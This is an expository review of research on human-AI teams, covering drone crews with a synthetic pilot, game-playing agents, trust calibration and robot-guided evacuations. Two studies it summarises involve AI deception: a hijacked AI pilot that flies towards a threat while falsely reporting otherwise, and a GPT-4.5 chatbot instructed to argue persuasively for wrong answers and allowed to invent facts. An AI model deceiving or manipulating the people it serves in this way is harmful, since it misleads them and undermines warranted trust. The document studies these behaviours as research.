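Here l is the length of a line, P(l) is how often lines of that length occur, and l_min is the minimum length for a line to count as a repeated sequence.

Let A be a minute in which only the navigator writes, B one in which the pilot and photographer write, and C one in which only the photographer writes. If a crew's first six minutes run A B C A B C, all three matches lie on one line, so determinism is 100 per cent. If they run A B C A C B, there are again three matches, but no two form a line, so determinism is zero with a minimum line length of two.

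The measure ignores the content of messages and counts silence as a pattern. Six minutes of silence produce 15 matches, 14 of them in lines, for a determinism of 93 per cent. This makes the results harder to interpret, because crews with the program were quieter than the others. In Demir and colleagues' example, the high determinism of a crew with the program came partly from stretches when all three members were silent. Such a crew may look rigid because it has a fixed routine or because it has stopped talking.

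In the second experiment, crews with the program had the highest average determinism and crews with a novice pilot had the lowest. Crews with an expert pilot came in between and performed best. Demir and colleagues describe the crews with the program as rigid, the novice crews as unstable, and the expert crews as "metastable", meaning that they keep to a pattern but can leave it when they need to.

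It makes sense that the middle should be best. Each target requires the same sequence of information, negotiation and feedback, so a crew that does it differently every time will waste effort working out who should write next. But a crew that cannot depart from its routine will struggle when a new target appears or a message goes missing. Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. When conditions changed, expert crews reorganized their communication, their use of the controls and the movement of the aircraft. Novice crews changed the last two but did little to reorganize their communication. Crews with the program reorganized all three less.

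However, the statistical support for three distinct types of crew is thinner than the labels suggest. According to Cooke's talk, novice crews had lower determinism than both other groups, but the talk reports no difference between expert crews and the program's crews. Another measure divides them differently. It starts from a coordination score for each target:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

where I, N and F are the times of the information, negotiation and feedback. If the navigator's information arrives two minutes before the feedback and the negotiation takes place one minute before it, κ is 2. A value below 1 means that the pilot and photographer negotiated before the navigator had supplied the information. The researchers then calculated whether disturbances in this score tended to die away or grow from target to target. On that measure, the program's crews were more stable than the rest, and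 expert crews were no different from novice ones.

The crews with the AI pilot were the most stable on both measures, so the finding that they were relatively rigid is fairly secure. The evidence that moderate rigidity improves performance is weaker, because the moderately rigid crews also had an expert pilot, who would have helped them however rigid they were. Comparing crews with the same kind of pilot would be a fairer test.

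### Display failures, pilot errors and a cyber attack

The third experiment came closer to such a comparison, because every crew had a pilot who followed the same script. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 crews that each flew ten missions over two sessions, held one or two weeks apart. A trained experimenter secretly played the synthetic pilot, using a restricted vocabulary but sending well-timed messages.

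The researchers introduced three kinds of problem. In an automation failure, the pilot's or photographer's display lost information or showed it incorrectly. In an autonomy failure, the AI pilot misunderstood a teammate, gave false information or did the wrong thing. In the cyber attack, near the end of the last mission, the hijacked pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous while claiming otherwise. Crews had roughly 400 seconds to recover from each problem.

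Crews recovered from 65 per cent of automation failures and 64 per cent of autonomy failures, but only nine of the 22 crews (41 per cent) overcame the attack. With so few crews, the true rate could be anywhere between about 23 and 61 per cent. The attack also came at the end of the busiest mission, which had 20 targets, and crews had never practised for it. These conditions, as well as the pilot's deceptive reports, may have made the attack harder to overcome.

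Crews got better at handling automation failures as the missions went on and worse at handling autonomy failures. If the photographer's display fails, another member may have the missing information, and the crew has to send it by an unusual route. An autonomy failure requires someone to notice that the AI pilot is behaving wrongly and keep correcting it until it responds. Members of one low-performing crew wrote more during the automation failure and solved it, but their navigator took no part during the autonomy failure.

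This difference may explain why no single level of rigidity was best. Crews recovered from automation failures most often when their communication was moderately predictable, and less often when it was very stable. They recovered from autonomy failures more often when their communication was more predictable and stable, probably because persistent correction means repeating similar messages.

These relationships are tentative. Communication patterns accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in recovery from automation failures and 28 per cent for autonomy failures. The analysis also treated 88 observations as independent, although they came from two people in each of 22 crews, measured twice, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Individual crews don't show a consistent pattern either. In the 2019 summary's example, the successful crew had lower determinism than the unsuccessful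 one (48 and 54 per cent), while in the 2021 paper's example the successful crew had higher determinism (56 and 51 per cent).

The experiment had no crews that knew they had a human pilot, so it cannot show whether people would have caught a human teammate's errors more often. They might have questioned a human more readily, or been slower to suspect a colleague of flying towards a threat.

### Would a language model do better?

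Much of the trouble in the second experiment came from the program's limited English. The researchers warned participants that it might not recognize "haere" as a misspelling of H-area, and that a message such as "A>3000" was too cryptic. The order of messages could also cause errors. If the navigator described the next waypoint in two messages and the photographer asked for more altitude in between, the program might apply the request to the wrong place.

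A current language model would have little trouble with the spelling or the abbreviations, and could probably tell from the context which waypoint the photographer meant. People could then write to it as they would to a colleague, without a template. This should reduce the repeated requests and the delay at each target. It might also raise the pilot's own score, if the program went off course because it misread messages.

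A pilot with better language skills would not necessarily volunteer information. Even a model that understands every message may send nothing until somebody writes to it, which is how chat assistants usually work. To report an altitude before the photographer asks, the pilot must track the photographer's task and have some rule or incentive for interrupting. Unlike the older program, a language model could learn the photographer's job from a short description, but its designers would still have to make it act on that knowledge at the right moment.

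The third experiment suggests that timing matters at least as much as vocabulary. The pilot had a restricted vocabulary and its teammates needed sheets of sample messages, yet crews volunteered more information and requested less as they gained experience. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment had no comparison group and ran twice as many missions as before. It does show that a crew can develop good habits with a teammate that has limited English.

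The expert pilot's script consisted largely of asking for particular information at particular points in the approach to a target, which a program could do with a simple timer and a checklist. Adding such prompts to the synthetic pilot might have helped more than extending its vocabulary, though none of these experiments tested this.

More recently, *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presented a system in which every member of a simulated team is a language model. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and the agents move around, talk to each other and give interviews afterwards. This could be a cheap way to test scripts for a synthetic pilot before recruiting participants. Because the teams include no humans, the system cannot show whether a human navigator stops volunteering information to a silent machine.

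A direct test would use the same language model as the pilot in two sets of human crews. In one set it would answer questions and request what it needed, and in the other it would also follow the expert's script. If both sets performed as well as crews with an expert human pilot, the old program's English was probably the main problem. If only the crews whose pilot followed the script did, designers of such teammates should worry less about how well a machine understands messages and more about when it sends them.

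## When an AI player outperforms people and the team does worse

The synthetic pilot in the drone crews had trouble with English, so language may explain much of what went wrong. But team performance also fell in a laboratory experiment with a Nintendo game, where there were no messages to misread. When a computer-controlled character that played better than almost every person replaced one human player, the team collected less for several rounds. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) conclude in *Super Mario Meets AI* that automation lowered team performance, increased coordination failures, and reduced trust and individual effort.

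### A better player joins the team

In Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), Bruce Kogut described the results of an experiment in which 110 two-person teams played Dash and Dine, a game in Super Mario Party. Two teams at a time shared a screen, and their four characters had one minute to fetch the ingredients for recipes. Partners collected ingredients together, and all four players had to avoid crashing into one another. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in automated player, and all the teams played six more. The AEA RCT Registry (2019) lists the trial as running from October 2019 to February 2020, so the automated player was much simpler than today's AI agents.

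Everyone first played alone. People collected an average of 6.4 ingredients per round and the automated player collected 7.5. Only 3 per cent of people outscored it. If individual scores added up, replacing an average person with the automated player would have raised a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9 per cent. But in the first round after the change, teams with an automated player collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than teams that kept their original members. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared by the last round. Harvard Business Review reports a total loss of about three ingredients. This fits the percentages, since a team that normally collects 12 or 13 per round would lose about one ingredient in the first round and half of one in each of the next four.

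The loss faded after about five minutes of play, but the machine's greater skill never gave its teams an advantage. In the last round, they only matched ordinary human teams. They might have pulled ahead with more practice, but the experiment ended there.

Neighbouring teams that kept both their human players also did worse in the first round, and Kogut says their losses made up half of the total drop. The change for these teams was that they now shared the screen with a character whose movements they did not know.

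Performance fell most in the weakest players' teams, while the most skilled players' teams gathered slightly more after gaining an automated partner. On output alone, replacing someone who collects five ingredients per round should help a team more than replacing someone who collects seven. Perhaps skilled players had enough spare attention to watch where their new partner went. Kogut advises managers to give AI teammates to their best workers first, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers measured skill rather than assigning it, so the skilled players may have differed in other ways. Their 2019 plan was to give an automated player to a third of the four-person groups. If they followed it, only about 18 teams had an automated member, or about six in each of three skill bands.

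### Collisions, lost effort or broken routines

The automated player could have weakened its team because people could not predict its moves, because they tried less hard, or because it broke routines they had built in the first six rounds. These explanations make different predictions about who should do worse and for how long.

Unpredictable movement is the best-supported explanation. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that after an automated player joined, people were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more. This explains why neighbouring teams also did worse. It also fits the quick recovery, since players need only a few rounds to learn roughly where a game character tends to go.

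Reduced effort is a plausible explanation, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when their AI was more accurate. In surveys during the game experiment, people with an automated teammate reported less motivation, effort and trust, and 84 per cent preferred human teammates even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. People also became less productive individually, but this may not reflect reduced effort, because a player who keeps colliding with a partner, or who reaches for an ingredient the partner has just taken, will collect less while trying just as hard.

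The timing also suggests that reduced effort was not the main cause. People were more suspicious of the automated player after playing with it than before, but by then the gap in output had closed. If resentment had caused the loss, the gap should have remained. The researchers surveyed people only at the midpoint and the end, so they cannot track effort from round to round.

A different task provides better evidence of lost effort. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023) had people complete a task in sequence, so nobody needed to dodge a partner. People who worked with algorithms did less well than those who worked with other people, especially when pay depended on the team's results. Corgnet and colleagues attribute this to weaker peer effects, since a person may work harder when a human colleague would see a slow performance or be let down by it.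 Working with a machine can evidently reduce effort, although collisions probably explain more of the teams' poor results in the game.

The evidence on broken routines is less clear, although the researchers designed the experiment to test their effect. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019), some groups keep the same partners for the first six rounds and can develop unspoken habits. Others change partners every round and have to rely more on talking. If broken habits cause the loss, it should be larger in the groups with fixed partners. Kogut's interview gives no result for this comparison. Columbia Business School suggests that skilled teams absorbed the automated player more easily because of their routines, which would mean that good routines help a team adapt, even though losing them may hurt it.

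Any new teammate can disrupt a team, so the plan also gave some groups a new human player. When asked whether the loss came simply from changing a teammate, Kogut replied that only the automated player had also disrupted neighbouring teams. That suggests the machine was more disruptive than a new person, but he didn't say how much performance fell in teams that gained a new human player. The 8 per cent loss is relative to teams that changed nobody, so part of it may come from replacing a teammate at all.

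Machines can prevent people from forming cooperative habits. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) had 150 pairs remotely drive robotic cars that could reach their goals only if someone gave way. Pairs without assistance learned to take turns, but pairs with automatic steering, which swerved for them, did not, and the effect lasted after the researchers switched the steering assistance off. Automatic braking instead made people more willing to give way. The machine assisted each driver and was not a teammate, but the result shows how a device can solve the immediate problem and leave people without an understanding they would otherwise have reached. Performance does not always suffer as a result. In a later experiment with 120 pairs, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*,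 Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that automatic steering improved performance even though it worked against reciprocity.

The loss does not always fade with practice. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) compared human teams with teams that included an AI agent as they controlled a simulated spacecraft in virtual reality. The teams with AI performed worse, especially when the task was harder, and their human members communicated less and were less engaged. These effects persisted even as people came to think better of the agent. The Nintendo players, by contrast, recovered their performance while still disliking their partner, so attitude surveys would have been a poor guide to performance in either experiment.

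### Partners trained with copies of themselves

AI researchers had already found that their own agents could be unpredictable partners. Many game-playing systems learn through self-play, playing a huge number of games with copies of themselves. This can produce an opponent that beats everyone in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game the copies may settle on habits that nobody else understands.

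Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows how this happens. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of clues about colours and numbers. They try to stack the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Two copies of an agent might learn that a clue about red cards means "discard your oldest card". This works perfectly between the copies but is useless with a partner who hasn't learned the same convention. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when learned agents from separate training runs played together, they scored slightly more than zero.

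*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested an agent trained to play with unfamiliar partners. Participants at MIT Lincoln Laboratory played a series of games with it and another with a bot that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. Scores were no better with the learned agent, and participants strongly disliked it. They found it confusing and unpredictable, according to MIT News' *Is diversity key to collaboration?*. They preferred the rule-based bot, whose play they could follow, and because both partners were machines, a general dislike of machines does not explain that preference.

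In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley found a similar weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to pass ingredients or keep out of each other's way. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. An agent that acts as if its partner will always make the most efficient move may wait in a doorway for a human who has gone the other way. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with real people.

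Both results come from early training methods, and later agents are considerably better partners. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) presents a Hanabi agent whose developer first modelled his own decisions, then trained the agent to play with that model. The agent learned to imitate a human, then found variations that suited a human partner better than imitation did. It averaged 16.5 points with people it had never played with before. The previous best average for a bot with human partners was 15, and pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17. The half-point gap between the agent's average and that of the human pairs means little because the players were different.

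In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues found that an agent could learn to play Overcooked with people without any human data. They trained it with a varied set of other agents, including half-trained ones that still made clumsy mistakes. People scored more with it than with agents trained by simple self-play, and preferred it. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent practised with a single partner across an enormous range of computer-generated layouts, and worked better with real people than competing agents did. Cooperating in so many kitchens apparently led it to develop general habits, such as keeping out of the way, because conventions that depended on one kitchen would fail in the next.

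These experiments show that the agents' poor teamwork with people came largely from narrow training. However, they mostly compare agents with each other, not with human teammates, which was the comparison that mattered in the Nintendo experiment. They therefore do not establish that a person would do better with the new agents than with a second person.

High scores may not make people like an agent either. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a follow-up to the Lincoln Laboratory study that had a wider range of Hanabi agents play with each other and selected some to play with people. Several features of an agent's play, including the diversity of its actions and how well it teamed with other AI agents, predicted a person's preference better than the score the two reached together. A developer who selects agents by score alone could therefore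 choose one that people would rather not work with.

### When people only believe their partner is a machine

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, by Beau Schelble, Nathan McNeese and colleagues, changed only the label on a team's third member, as the first drone experiment did. People who thought this teammate was artificial performed worse overall than those who thought it was human, but significantly better on the most difficult task.

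The label also changed how well people felt their team understood one another, but had no significant effect on how similar their mental models of the task were. Its effect elsewhere would be hard to predict, because it changed direction within one experiment and the label had no detectable effect on the drone crews' mission scores. Some of the first-round loss in the Nintendo game may have come from people's expectations of a machine, but those expectations could account for the extra collisions only if they were wrong in a very specific way.

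Teams mixing people and AI outscored all-human teams in *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), which used real AI teammates. Three players ran the police, fire and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city. Each emergency needed particular vehicles, often in a set order. A tanker collision needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. The experiment had ten teams of three people, ten with one AI member, ten with two and ten all-AI teams. The AI had learned all three roles over 200,000 rounds of simulation. The researchers recruited the human participants online and paid them $3 each. Participants read a training page and played five five-minute games.

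The all-AI teams scored highest. Teams with one AI member did as well as teams with two, and both beat the all-human teams by a wide margin. These differences did not change significantly over the five games. But people in the mixed teams rated their shared understanding at about 43 or 44 points out of 100, compared with 75 in the all-human teams. The paper's abstract reports this as 58 per cent lower, but the drop is about 41 per cent. The error probably arose because the mixed teams' ratings were 58 per cent as high as those of the all-human teams.

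The low ratings may have been accurate rather than a sign of bias against machines. Participants rated whether their teammates listened well and tried to express their opinions, and the AI members could not use the chat. McNeese and colleagues also found that teams with higher ratings tended to score lower. This does not show that feeling like a team makes people perform worse, because the analysis pooled all-human teams, which had high ratings and low scores, with mixed teams, which had low ratings and high scores.

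### Where AI raised performance

AI has often improved results in knowledge work. In a field experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, *Organization Science*, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI.

Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher, according to a summary by AI Native Landscape. A gain of 0.37 would move an average performer to about the 64th percentile. AI therefore added 0.37 for one person but only 0.15 for a pair, which suggests that it supplied some of the same help as a human partner. A second person still seemed useful for exceptional work, as pairs with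 AI were three times as likely as individuals without it to produce a solution in the top 10 per cent.

People who used AI also wrote proposals that balanced technical and commercial considerations, whatever their background. They reported more positive emotions, whereas the Nintendo players became less motivated. The researchers attribute these positive emotions to an interface that people could talk to. The automated Nintendo player could not explain where it was going or take a request to wait.

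In field experiments, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. Partners exchanged messages and worked on the same advertisement in real time, and the agent could edit the text and images itself. In the first version of the paper, productivity per worker was 60 per cent higher in human-AI pairs than in human pairs. The human-AI pairs wrote better text but produced worse images. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on social media, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

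The 60 per cent figure compares output per human worker. If each person in a human pair accounts for ten advertisements, the pair makes 20, while one person working with an agent makes 16. The Nintendo experiment measured the output of the whole team, and by that measure the AI agent lowered performance here too. An employer may still consider the mixed pair a success because it pays one salary instead of two, but a drone crew may not if it can't add more teams to the mission.

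In the advertising experiment, people paired with an agent also sent 23 per cent fewer social messages, yet output per person was higher. Kogut blames falling sociability for the loss of motivation in the Nintendo teams. Small talk takes up working time when people do their job by typing, but it takes almost no time in a one-minute game and may help players in the same room coordinate.

### What made the tasks different

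The largest difference is how quickly people had to adjust to the machine. A Nintendo player had a fraction of a second to avoid a collision, and the team could not recover the seconds a collision used up. A Procter & Gamble employee could read a poor suggestion, think about it and ask for another. The advertising teams worked in real time, but if an agent rewrote a sentence badly, its partner could change it back.

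The emergency-response game was also timed, and AI helped there, so speed alone does not explain the results. Its players had to coordinate, but the screen handled much of the coordination by listing the vehicles each emergency needed and showing which had arrived. Players controlled separate vehicles and could not block each other's path, so a person could work well with the AI without predicting what it would do next. The AI was also far more practised than its human teammates, so it had more room to raise the score than the automated Nintendo player, which had a 17 per cent advantage.

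Control over the machine's contribution also mattered. The employees at Procter & Gamble decided what to ask the AI and what to keep, so they could ignore it when it did not help. A bad suggestion could still mislead them, as happened to the doctors and puzzle-solvers described earlier, but the AI could not interfere with their own work. The Nintendo players could not decline the automated player's help.

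None of these experiments changed one of these features while holding the others constant, so the relative importance of the features is uncertain. A good first test would be to hide the list of required vehicles from the human players in the emergency-response game, so they had to work out from the AI's moves what it was about to send. If the mixed teams then lost their lead, that would be strong evidence that the AI had helped because people didn't need to predict its moves.

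## How trust follows, or fails to follow, a machine's errors

The Nintendo players adapted to the automated player within a few rounds, partly because they noticed every collision immediately. People who take a machine's advice often learn of its errors late or never, and they may draw the wrong lesson from the errors they do see.

### Right on average, wrong in each case

Besides calibration and resolution (how far trust rises and falls with the machine's capability), Lee and See assess the specificity of trust, or how closely it attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a system's alarm but doubt its diagnoses. An operator with high temporal specificity notices when a system that worked yesterday fails today. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice when their automated navigation system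 malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

An operator can trust a machine the right amount on average and still do worse than someone who ignores it. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 90 per cent of the time on open ground and 60 per cent under trees, and half the vehicles are in each place. An operator working alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both. One who follows the software on open ground and their own eyes under trees will be right 82.5 per cent of the time. A second operator does the opposite, perhaps because the only errors they have seen happened in the open, and is right 67.5 per cent of the time. Both operators would correctly say that the software is right 75 per cent of the time, so a questionnaire about its overall accuracy would not distinguish them.

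In Lee and See's account, trust rests on information about what the machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, someone who knows only that a system has always been right has no way to interpret its first mistake. If they also knew that it works from colour images, they would expect trouble at dusk.

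A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people worse at catching a machine's failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

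### What one failure does to trust

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, and a simple model gives a standard for how much. Suppose an operator treats their starting expectation as if it came from earlier cases, *a* of them right and *b* wrong, and adds each new case to the count. The accuracy they expect is then

(a + right answers) / (a + b + all answers)

An operator who reasons perfectly and starts out expecting 90 per cent accuracy, as if they had seen nine right answers out of ten, lowers that estimate to 82 per cent if the machine's first answer is wrong. If the error comes after 20 right answers, the estimate drops only from 97 to 94 per cent. An early error should therefore reduce trust more at the time. Higher expectations also slow recovery, because returning to the starting level after one error takes *a*/*b* right answers, which is nine for an operator who expected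 90 per cent accuracy and 19 for one who expected 95.

Manzey and colleagues measured the recovery in their second experiment with the simulated life-support system. The 88 participants were engineering students, and for half of them the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, trust fell sharply after this failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then rose slowly. They estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure, although the last trust rating before the aid failed again came after 15. Twenty is close to what the model predicts for someone who expected 95 per cent accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that people overreact.

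Students who had seen the failure kept checking the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, even as their reported trust recovered. They opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify later diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not, though this comparison rests on only 11 errors. The length of the aid's good record made no detectable difference. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 after 20. This does not fit well with the idea that people grow more careless with every uneventful period, although two hours may be too short for the effect to appear.

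Evidence on the timing of errors is less consistent. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that people lose more trust when an AI makes mistakes early, even if it is accurate afterwards, and forgive later mistakes. But a 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports higher trust after an early error than after a late one. Part of the conflict could be explained by when trust was measured. Someone who rates a machine at the end of a session has had time to regain trust after an early error but not after a late one. Under the simple model, the order should not matter by then, because both sequences contain the same number of right and wrong answers, and recent errors deserve more weight only if the machine may have changed.

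Error timing made no significant difference to how closely the Berlin participants followed the advice. The more useful question is therefore how timing affects people's willingness to follow AI advice, which Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) pose in *The Trust Recovery Journey*.

Trust also depends on the kind of error. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, who found that people lost trust in an aid when it failed at tasks they could easily do themselves. This reaction makes sense if the same tasks are easy for people and machines, since an aid that fails at easy tasks will then probably fail at hard ones. But software may mistake a bus in plain view for a tank and still be better than a person at finding a tank under camouflage netting. An operator who stops using the software after seeing it misidentify the bus loses its help with the harder task.

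In the business-school experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen a statistical model make errors were less willing to use it. But participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole task, so they could not follow the model where it was strong and overrule it where it was weak. The result therefore concerns their overall level of trust, not its resolution, meaning how closely trust matches differences in the model's reliability.

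### Language models that are always wrong

Dietvorst's participants saw the true results beside the forecasts, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

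In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the chatbot that had always been right changed the minds of 95 per cent of students, and the one that had always been wrong changed the minds of 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the chatbot was about as persuasive after four false arguments in a row (89 per cent) as it was when it had always been right (90 per cent).

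In the first two experiments, the final question was one the student had felt unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, persuasion was harder because the student had answered the final question correctly with about 95 per cent confidence and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random. The table shows the share of students who gave up their right answer after a conversation.

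| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues stress that trust in the chatbot started high and was then lost. Their third experiment also provides evidence that trust can be gained, because feedback raised the reliable chatbot's influence from 38 to 67 per cent. Each group had only about 50 students, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

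The 67 per cent who gave up a correct answer had good reason to side with the chatbot on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen the four earlier questions so that each student's confident first answers were right on two and wrong on two. Students who received feedback had therefore seen the chatbot answer all four correctly while they got only two right, and they had no way to tell that its argument on the fifth was false.

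Students had some ability to detect bad advice. In the first two experiments combined, on the first question, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded 84 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Students felt confident about those questions. On questions they were unsure about, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

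In the second experiment, students also rated the always-right chatbot as wrong less often than the always-wrong one, though they followed the two equally. They had some sense of how well a chatbot performed, but it did not affect their decisions. They were worse at judging a chatbot's purpose. Even with feedback, students who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

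In the third experiment, a plain hint naming an answer persuaded 17 per cent of participants, compared with 42 per cent for a conversation. In a fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83 per cent of participants and human advisers persuaded 65 per cent, and a good record helped the chatbot more than it helped the humans. But the chatbot was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to invent facts. An assistant trained to express uncertainty might have given people more clues to its errors.

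Feedback can make decisions worse in the short run when people read too much into one bad outcome, which is weak evidence about the next case. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who saw the results of their predictions generally trusted an AI more and performed better over time. But when they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have on their own, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors.

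### Following a robot that had just failed

During a staged fire, people followed a robot even after seeing it make a mistake. The experiment, reported in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), involved 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who were not told what it was about. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

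All 26 participants in the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. With a group that small, the true rate of following could be as low as 75 per cent, which would still be high. People also tend to leave a building the way they came in, so participants went against a strong habit when they followed the robot.

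The other 16 people took part in small follow-up tests. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, with six people, it pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two of the six squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit, as Gizmodo Australia reports. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again. In total, 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit, according to R&D World (2016). Outside the dark-room group, one person in 36 used the marked exit.

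Following the robot was clearly a mistake only in the dark-room test. The robot had eventually found the conference room, and people in a smoky hallway might reasonably suppose that a machine built for evacuations was leading them to a better exit. The experiment shows that an earlier failure did not stop people from following the robot, but not that they ignored evidence of danger.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers themselves raised doubts about the realism of the test. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the study. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. The possibility that participants thought they had to follow the robot is especially hard to dismiss, because the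 experiment began with instructions to follow this same robot. Just as many participants might have followed a person standing in the hallway and pointing the same way, but no group was tested with a person.

Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), for example, people had to get out of a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the staged fire. But refusing the robot was also easier in the virtual maze, where the experiment offered that choice, while walking away from a robot in a hallway may feel like abandoning the experiment.

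People can also regain trust in a robot after it makes a mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the same research group found that an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could repair the damage. These worked when the robot gave them as it asked people to follow it again, but failed when it gave them straight after the mistake. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more willing to follow a robot whose directions differed from the crowd's movement. Apologies and explanations don't improve the robot's navigation, so if it is still a poor guide, repairing trust makes calibration worse.

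### Practising with failures

People questioned the robot only when they could see it make an error during the emergency itself. Training can expose people to such errors in advance, and experiments with the life-support simulation tested this directly, which the West Point comparison could not do.

In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail. In the test, 21 per cent of the 24 participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented commission errors. The later experiment with 88 students is better evidence that seeing one wrong diagnosis prevents them.

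The training did not make people check more while the aid was silent, so it left them open to omission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training that included missed faults. They told all their trainees that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. In the later test, these trainees looked at the system's readings about 19 times a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with 14 for the others.

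When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of those who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the second group had from training, but in a real control room that first missed alarm might lead to an accident.

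The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74 per cent of participants accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. By then everyone had worked with an aid that had twice failed to raise an alarm. They had become wary of relying on it to raise alarms, but they still believed its diagnoses.

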